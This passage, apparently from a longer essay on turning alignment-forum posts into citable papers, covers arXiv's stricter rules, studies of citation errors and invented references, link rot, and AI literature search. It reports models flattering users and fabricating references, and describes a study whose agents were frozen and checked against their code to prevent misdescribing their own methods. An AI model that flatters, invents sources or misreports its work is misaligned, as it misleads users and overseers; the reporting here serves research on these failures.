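Some forum work will have trouble getting into the journal. A commenter asked whether it would take very speculative philosophy, arguing that most of the key questions in alignment are philosophical. One of the editors was sympathetic but worried that "even a slight perception of softness" could hurt a new technical journal, and said they could only review subjects for which they had a good editor. The journal also won't take replications of experiments at first, which is a pity, because Navaie found none in the pilot.

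In *The Alignment Journal*, MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) explain the reasoning behind the journal, including how journals confer status. A new journal has little status to confer, even with Paul Christiano as an adviser and Jan Kulveit as a senior editor. The journal does offer stable records that indexes can pick up, and these solve a good part of the citation problem without any prestige.

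### arXiv gets stricter

On 31 October 2025, arXiv's computer science section stopped taking review articles and position papers unless a journal or conference had first accepted them after peer review (*Attention Authors*, 2025). The Decoder reported that arXiv had never officially accepted these types of papers, but moderators had let them in at their discretion. The change doesn't affect ordinary research papers.

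arXiv added more restrictions in 2026 (Gault, 2026). Since January, new authors have needed an endorsement from someone who already publishes there, whereas an academic email address used to be enough. In May, arXiv announced one-year bans for people who submit careless AI-generated papers. Invented references can lead to a ban, as can leftover remarks from the model, such as an instruction to fill in the real numbers (CERN Courier, 2026). Anyone who uses a language model to write the related-work section for an old post should therefore check every entry.

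On 1 October 2026, arXiv limited every submitter to two new papers a month, with no more than three under consideration at once. Submissions had doubled in two years, to 40,363 that September. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, called the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation and works out what to expect of authors who use AI. Avasthi (2026) objected that rejected papers count towards the two, and that the amount of science entering the record each month would now depend on how much time volunteers have to check it. The limit applies to the submitter and not to every co-author, so telescoper (2026), a physics blogger, expected large collaborations to get around it by taking turns to submit.

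The arXiv limit of two submissions a month hardly matters to someone converting one good post, but it rules out uploading a large back catalogue. Stuart Armstrong had 154 items in the alignment foundations cluster that Kirchner and colleagues studied. Uploading that many posts by himself would take him 77 months, or nearly six and a half years.

An author probably couldn't submit each post in a sequence to arXiv as a separate paper, because moderators can ask authors to combine similar submissions, and they look out for thin papers and single studies split into several. Many forum sequences consist of short posts that each add one small piece. Their authors would do better to merge the series into one paper, as Hubinger, Jermyn and their co-authors did with their work on conditioning language models.

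The rule on position papers is a bigger obstacle, because so many influential posts are arguments, research agendas or surveys. Moderators can also decline research proposals. An experiment like nostalgebraist's would still qualify once someone had written it up properly. But a moderator might now consider a taxonomy like Manheim and Garrabrant's, which arXiv accepted in 2018, to be a position paper. The endorsement rule also makes submission harder for students and independent researchers, who are the least likely to know an endorser even though they are the most likely to need a citable record.

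So the 2023 compromise now works best for posts with original results. A paper based on a conceptual post may need a journal's acceptance before arXiv will take it, the reverse of the usual order. The Alignment Journal seems well suited to this, but it is too new for anyone to know how arXiv's moderators will treat its decisions.

Authors who only want a permanent identifier have easier options. In response to the 2025 rule, Stanford Libraries reminded Stanford researchers that the university's repository would give their preprints a DOI immediately. Zenodo, a repository run by the physics laboratory CERN, does the same for people without a university affiliation. Neither has arXiv's audience of researchers who check new papers every day, so authors would still have to find readers. For alignment research, the obvious place to look is the forum where the post began.

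## What formal citation does and how far links do the same

Turning a post into a paper gets it into reference lists, which is only worth the trouble if references do something that links don't. It is fairer to compare forum links with the references in real papers than with those in an ideal paper, which would credit the right people, describe their work accurately and cite sources that stay put. Researchers have been checking the references in real papers since the 1980s, and some of the results are embarrassing.

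The table compares a reference in a paper with a link in a forum post on six jobs people expect a citation to do.

| Job | Reference in a paper | Where it fails | Link in a post | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letting readers check a claim | Identifies the source | Usually points to a whole work | Opens the source, sometimes at the right passage | The passage may have changed |
| Giving credit | Gives the author, title and year | Can credit the wrong person | Leads to a page with the author's name | The sentence itself may name nobody |
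| Stating what is new | The text around it compares the two works | May be a bare list | The text around it can do the same | Usually doesn't |
| Making work findable | Bibliographies lead back, indexes lead forward | Indexes leave out most posts | Links lead back, "Mentioned in" leads forward | The list leaves out papers and other sites |
| Allowing counts | Indexes count citing works | Praise and criticism count the same | Pingbacks are easy to count | Many have nothing to do with research |
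| Lasting | Fixed text, often with a DOI | Cited web pages disappear or change | Works while the site does | Everything depends on one site |

### Checking a claim against its source

The best figures on citation accuracy come from medicine. Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, combined 46 studies in which researchers checked whether the cited source supported the claim. Of 32,074 citations, they estimate that 16.9% were wrong and 8.0% seriously wrong. In one serious case, authors made a confident statement about memory in Korsakoff's syndrome and cited sources that never mentioned the condition. In a minor case, "42 abscesses in 40 patients" became 42 patients.

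At those rates, a paper that backs up 40 claims with sources has about seven errors, three of them serious. The individual studies vary a lot, and Baethge and Jergas would expect a new one to find an error rate anywhere from 5% to 46%. Machine learning may be better or worse than medicine. The researcher who gave up on related-work sections in 2026 had noticed plenty of misrepresentation in conference submissions but hadn't counted it.

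The error rate also stayed flat for papers published between 1984 and 2022, even though looking up a source went from a trip to the library to a click or two. Authors apparently got no more careful. This is a reason to doubt that one-click links alone will make forum posts accurate, since links help only if people follow them.

Links do help readers who want to check a citation. An author can link to a particular heading or comment, while a machine-learning paper normally cites a whole work, so the reader may have to search 30 pages for the relevant line. Readers who doubt a citation can also say so directly below the text, as Shlegeris did when Hendrycks quoted his own earlier article. In a paper, that citation might have been a bracketed number that few readers would have looked up.

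Nobody seems to have measured how often forum authors misdescribe the posts they link to. The medical method would work here with little change. Two people would take a random sample of links that support a specific claim, read the linked posts and judge each claim independently. Raters agreed well in the seven medical studies that reported agreement, so the judgement isn't too subjective to be useful.

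### References to works that don't exist

Language models have added a new kind of error, the citation of works that don't exist. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) reports that at least 53 (about 1%) of the 5,290 papers accepted for NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, contained such citations, and that the reviewers had missed all of these citations.

Invented references quickly became more common during 2025. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) examined 17,842 papers from three conferences on language processing. The researchers' software picked out references that seemed to point to papers on arXiv or from the same group of conferences, then looked for each title in several databases. If it found no title at least 90% similar, the researchers searched by hand. They confirmed invented references in 20 papers from 2024 (0.28%) and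 275 papers from 2025 (2.59%).

These are minimum figures, since the researchers checked only some references and gave authors the benefit of the doubt. They also warn against assuming that a language model wrote the papers, because authors may have copied a false entry from Google Scholar or a reference manager. In computing education, *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) found three invented references in one conference's 2025 proceedings and 17 in its 2026 proceedings.

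The manual check was essential, because only one in ten of the 2,950 papers the software flagged turned out to contain an invented reference. A widely quoted figure for another conference, ICLR 2026, comes from the stage before such a check, so it doesn't show how many citations were false. *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* (2026) reports that the detection company GPTZero flagged 9,000 of the 700,000 citations in that year's submissions as needing a closer look.

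*Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026) shows how wrong an automated count can be. In January 2026, İlter reported that 17% of the citations in 50 survey papers on language models led nowhere. A reader's question led İlter to check again and, in November, to replace the paper with a correction. The original software had read the references from PDF files, often joining an identifier to the text after it, and had extracted nothing from 16 of the papers. Using the papers' source files instead, İlter found 13 invented references out of 9,012 (0.14%), 11 of them in just two papers.

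Nine of the 13 references mixed real details with false ones. One gave the correct arXiv number for *Self-Refine*, a real paper, but with invented authors and extra words in the title. A reader who followed the number would find a paper on the right subject and would probably think the reference was fine.

The largest audit covers 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, conservatively estimates that 146,932 references were invented in 2025 alone. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) reports that audit's 2025 rate of invented references on arXiv as 0.39%. Even this is small compared with the error rate Baethge and Jergas found. If other fields resemble medicine, a reference is about 40 times as likely to misdescribe a real work as to cite one that doesn't exist. Invented references get more attention because they are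 easier to prove and more shameful.

Forum links are less prone to this problem. A wrong address usually leads to an error page. If the address is right, the title and the author's name come from the post itself, so nobody can garble them. A link can still lead to a real post that doesn't support the claim, which is the more common failure in papers too.

### Credit, and saying what is new

References can also credit the wrong people. In the medical studies, about 5% of citations were to a secondary source, such as a review article that mentioned the finding, so the credit went to that source instead of the people who did the research. Invented references make this worse, since Yin found that they disproportionately credit men and already prominent scholars.

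The same thing happens on the forums when authors link to a summary, such as Chan's nine theses, instead of the posts it summarises. The summary is probably more useful to readers, but linking to it gives less credit to the people who had the idea. Many links also have no name beside them, so readers learn whose idea it was only if they click.

Academic authors also cite for reasons other than giving credit. *Web links as analogues of citations* (Smith, 2004) repeats a list of motives that Eugene Garfield, the founder of the Science Citation Index, drew up in 1964. The list includes paying homage, identifying a method, providing background, and correcting, criticising or disputing earlier work. Some motives are more self-interested. *How and Why do Researchers Reference Data?* (2023) describes a survey in which strategic considerations influenced authors' choices more often than how well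 they knew a work or how good they thought it was.

People usually call a citation perfunctory if the paper would lose nothing without it. The survey asked about motives, so it doesn't show what share of references are perfunctory. Forum authors have less reason to add perfunctory links, because a journal may reject a paper for leaving out an important reference, but nobody takes down a post for leaving out a link. A forum link is therefore more likely to be there because the author wanted it. But you can infer very little from a missing link, since nobody required the author to look for earlier work.

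Authors have to explain in their own sentences what is new, as Steinhardt asked for in 2022, because neither a reference list nor a set of links shows how a paper differs from the works it cites. They can do this as well with three links and a clear paragraph as with formal citations.

### Why a link count is not a citation count

Links work best for finding later work. Readers of a paper need an index to find the papers that cite it, while a post's own page lists later posts that link to it. The list is free and links directly to both criticism and praise. The number of entries is not equivalent to a citation count, though it's tempting to treat it as one.

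About 25 years ago, web researchers also wondered whether links between university websites could be used to measure research. In *Motivations for academic web site interlinking*, Wilkinson, Harries and colleagues (2003) took a random sample of 414 links between British university websites and tried to work out why each one existed. They judged that over 90% had a broadly scholarly purpose, such as teaching or collaboration, but that only two were equivalent to a journal citation. They also found it very hard to agree on a single main reason for each link.

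Smith got a much higher figure by choosing targets closer to research. He took 150 links to 15 sites, including electronic journals, research institutes and individual researchers' pages, and classed 20% as similar to citations. He did the classification alone, as a first trial, so the exact figure doesn't mean much. But the gap between 20% and less than 1% shows how much the share depends on which pages you sample.

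Academic blogs are closer to forum posts than university home pages are. *Scholarly hyperwriting* (Luzón, 2009) analysed the links in 15 such blogs. The bloggers used links to carry on conversations and build knowledge together, which sounds a lot like citation. They also used them to find their place in a community, publicise their research, make the blog more visible and organise its content. All of these uses have counterparts in LessWrong's self-links, series and welcome threads.

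*Scholarly use of social media and altmetrics* (2016), a review of earlier studies, reports a correlation of only about 0.1 to 0.2 between a paper's mentions in blogs and its formal citations, so one count explains at most about 4% of the variation in the other. This is partly because blogs mention few papers at all, but bloggers also paid disproportionate attention to retracted papers.

None of these studies looked at a research forum, and a link between alignment posts is surely more like a citation than a link between university home pages is. The share of pingbacks that resemble citations could well be above Smith's 20%. It could also vary a lot between posts. Most of the FAQ's incoming links came from welcome threads, while most links to *interpreting GPT* probably come from people who used the logit lens. Two posts with 40 pingbacks each may therefore have had very different effects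 on research, and the only way to tell is to read the posts that link to them.

Formal citation counts have a milder version of the same weakness, since Garfield's list of reasons for citing includes criticism and homage. But a paper's references are nearly always to things its authors at least claim are relevant, and they don't include navigation links, such as a link to the next chapter.

### Dead links and edited posts

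Papers change less than posts do, but the web pages they cite can still change or disappear. In *Scholarly Context Not Found*, Klein, Van de Sompel and colleagues (2014) collected over a million references to web pages from articles published between 1997 and 2012. They tested whether each address still worked and whether a web archive had a copy from around the time of the citation. One in five of all the articles, and seven in ten of those that cited any web pages, had at least one reference whose original context readers could no longer recover.

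Klein and colleagues call this reference rot, and divide it into link rot, where the page is gone, and content drift, where the page's content has changed. Drift is harder to notice because the link still works. *Examining persistence of European open repository infrastructure* (2026) describes a follow-up by some of the same researchers, in which more than 75% of references led to pages that had changed since they were cited. In a study of doctoral theses, 23% of the links were dead and about half of the pages had changed.

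More recent papers have fewer dead links, mainly because their links are younger. *The Rise of Open Science* (2023) looked at links to data and methods, and found problems with about 15% of those from 2011 and less than 5% of those from 2021. The host also matters. For software engineering papers from 2017 to 2022, *Research Artifacts in Software Engineering Publications* (2024) found that 32.6% of links to temporary online storage were dead, compared with 11.8% of links to personal home pages and 9.4% of all links.

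Nearly all links between forum posts lead to the same site, so they will mostly survive or fail together. So far they have mostly survived, although old address formats have caused trouble. But Lightcone Infrastructure only narrowly raised the minimum it needed to keep the site open in 2026. If the site closed, every link between its posts could stop working at once. The text would survive in outside copies, such as the one on Hugging Face, but somebody would have to repair the links.

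Content drift is the more immediate problem. Klein and colleagues hardly worry about it for journal articles, because a PDF doesn't normally change. But an author can edit a post after other people have linked to it. For example, readers who follow Soares's link to Turner's diamond story now see Turner's later note about maximizers first, and may well wonder how Soares missed it.

LessWrong's software stores past revisions, but an ordinary post page shows the current text, and readers may not be able to open the version that someone else was answering. A web archive can help if it saved the page at about the right time. A simpler safeguard is for critics to quote the sentence they object to and give the date. Authors can also mark changes with a dated note, as Arditi did during the dispute over citations and nostalgebraist did with the later results.

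Editing is still useful because it lets authors put a correction where every later reader will see it, as Chan did after Byrnes objected. A published paper with the same mistake would stay unchanged, and the correction would appear somewhere else. arXiv handles corrections best because it numbers each version of a paper.

### What AI search can take over

Language models are changing how researchers find earlier work, though early models were bad at finding it. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes a test in which researchers removed the citations from 166 machine-learning papers and asked three models from 2024 or earlier to suggest the missing references. Only 64 to 68% of the suggestions were real papers. Letting a model look things up reduces the number of invented references but doesn't eliminate them.

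*AI models no longer invent references, but flatter more and more* (Gubailovsky, 2026), a Russian news report from November, describes a Stanford study that repeated old tests of well-known weaknesses on 20 models, the latest from the end of 2026. The newest models almost never invented a reference, a great improvement over older ones. Published papers will probably take a while to reflect this, since some authors use older models and many papers appear months after they are written.

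A bias towards famous work may last longer. In the test with 166 papers, the real papers that the models suggested had a median of 1,326 more citations than the ones the authors had cited. In a larger test with one of the same models, about 90% of the real suggestions were among the most-cited 10% in their field. A forum post with three pingbacks and no record in a citation index is far outside that group. A current model that searches the web might still find the post, but nobody seems to have tested this on the forums.

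In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents do the whole research process, from reading earlier work to running experiments. (Kirchner also led the 2022 study that mapped forum posts and arXiv papers.) The research covered ten kinds of misbehaviour in small language models, such as flattering the user or giving in to a harmful request. For each one, four agents surveyed the existing research. Five others then read the survey, proposed training methods and tested them, building on one another's results through their own shared forum.

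Before each test, the agent had to write a short paper with a related-work section that cited at least five works. The system then froze the paper so the agent couldn't rewrite its reasons after seeing the result. Another model compared the paper with the agent's code and rejected it if they didn't match. This checked whether the agent had described its own method honestly, but not whether it had described the cited works correctly.

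The initial survey seemed to help. In an experiment on flattery, the agents' best method closed 29.4% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score when they had the survey, and 20.7% when they didn't. Removing their shared forum lowered the result from 23.3% to 17.1%. Each figure comes from a single run, and the two starting figures (29.4% and 23.3%) differ by about as much as the drop from removing the forum, so these results are only suggestive.

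The agents also tended to follow the dominant research on each problem. For flattery, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-flattering answers, a variation on a well-known earlier approach. For harmful requests, they combined ordinary safety training with editing the refusal direction, which Arditi's team first reported on the forum. Chen and colleagues cite the paper version. Agents that explored more widely scored no better, so this narrowness didn't hurt the results. But a search that keeps leading everyone to the same few papers helps a neglected post little more than a front page that does the same.

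Search can still do most of the work of finding earlier research, and some of the checking. A model can open a cited source and compare it with the claim, a tedious check that people evidently often skip. People still need to review the results. İlter used Claude to help judge the doubtful references, then reviewed its verdicts. An automatic comparison of authors' names had caught only two of the nine references that mixed real and false details. A model could also sort pingbacks into real follow-ups and housekeeping, which would make the counts far more useful.

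Credit is different because it depends on what happened before the author started writing. A search can find two posts that make the same argument, but it can't show whether the second author had read the first post, heard the idea in conversation or thought of it independently. Only the second author would know, and may not remember.

A model can do only part of the work of stating what is new. It can find the closest earlier paper and list the differences, perhaps better than a tired author would, but readers still need to know which difference the author thinks matters, so that they can hold the author to it. In the 2023 dispute, Hendrycks and Steinhardt couldn't have learned from a list of differences whether Turner's team was claiming a new method or a new use for an old one.

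AI agents that do research could eventually leave better records of what they read than human researchers do. Software can log every document an agent opens, in order, and nobody has such a log for a person who has been reading the forum for ten years. The log would show what the agent could have borrowed, but if it listed 200 pages, readers still couldn't tell from it which one gave the agent the idea.
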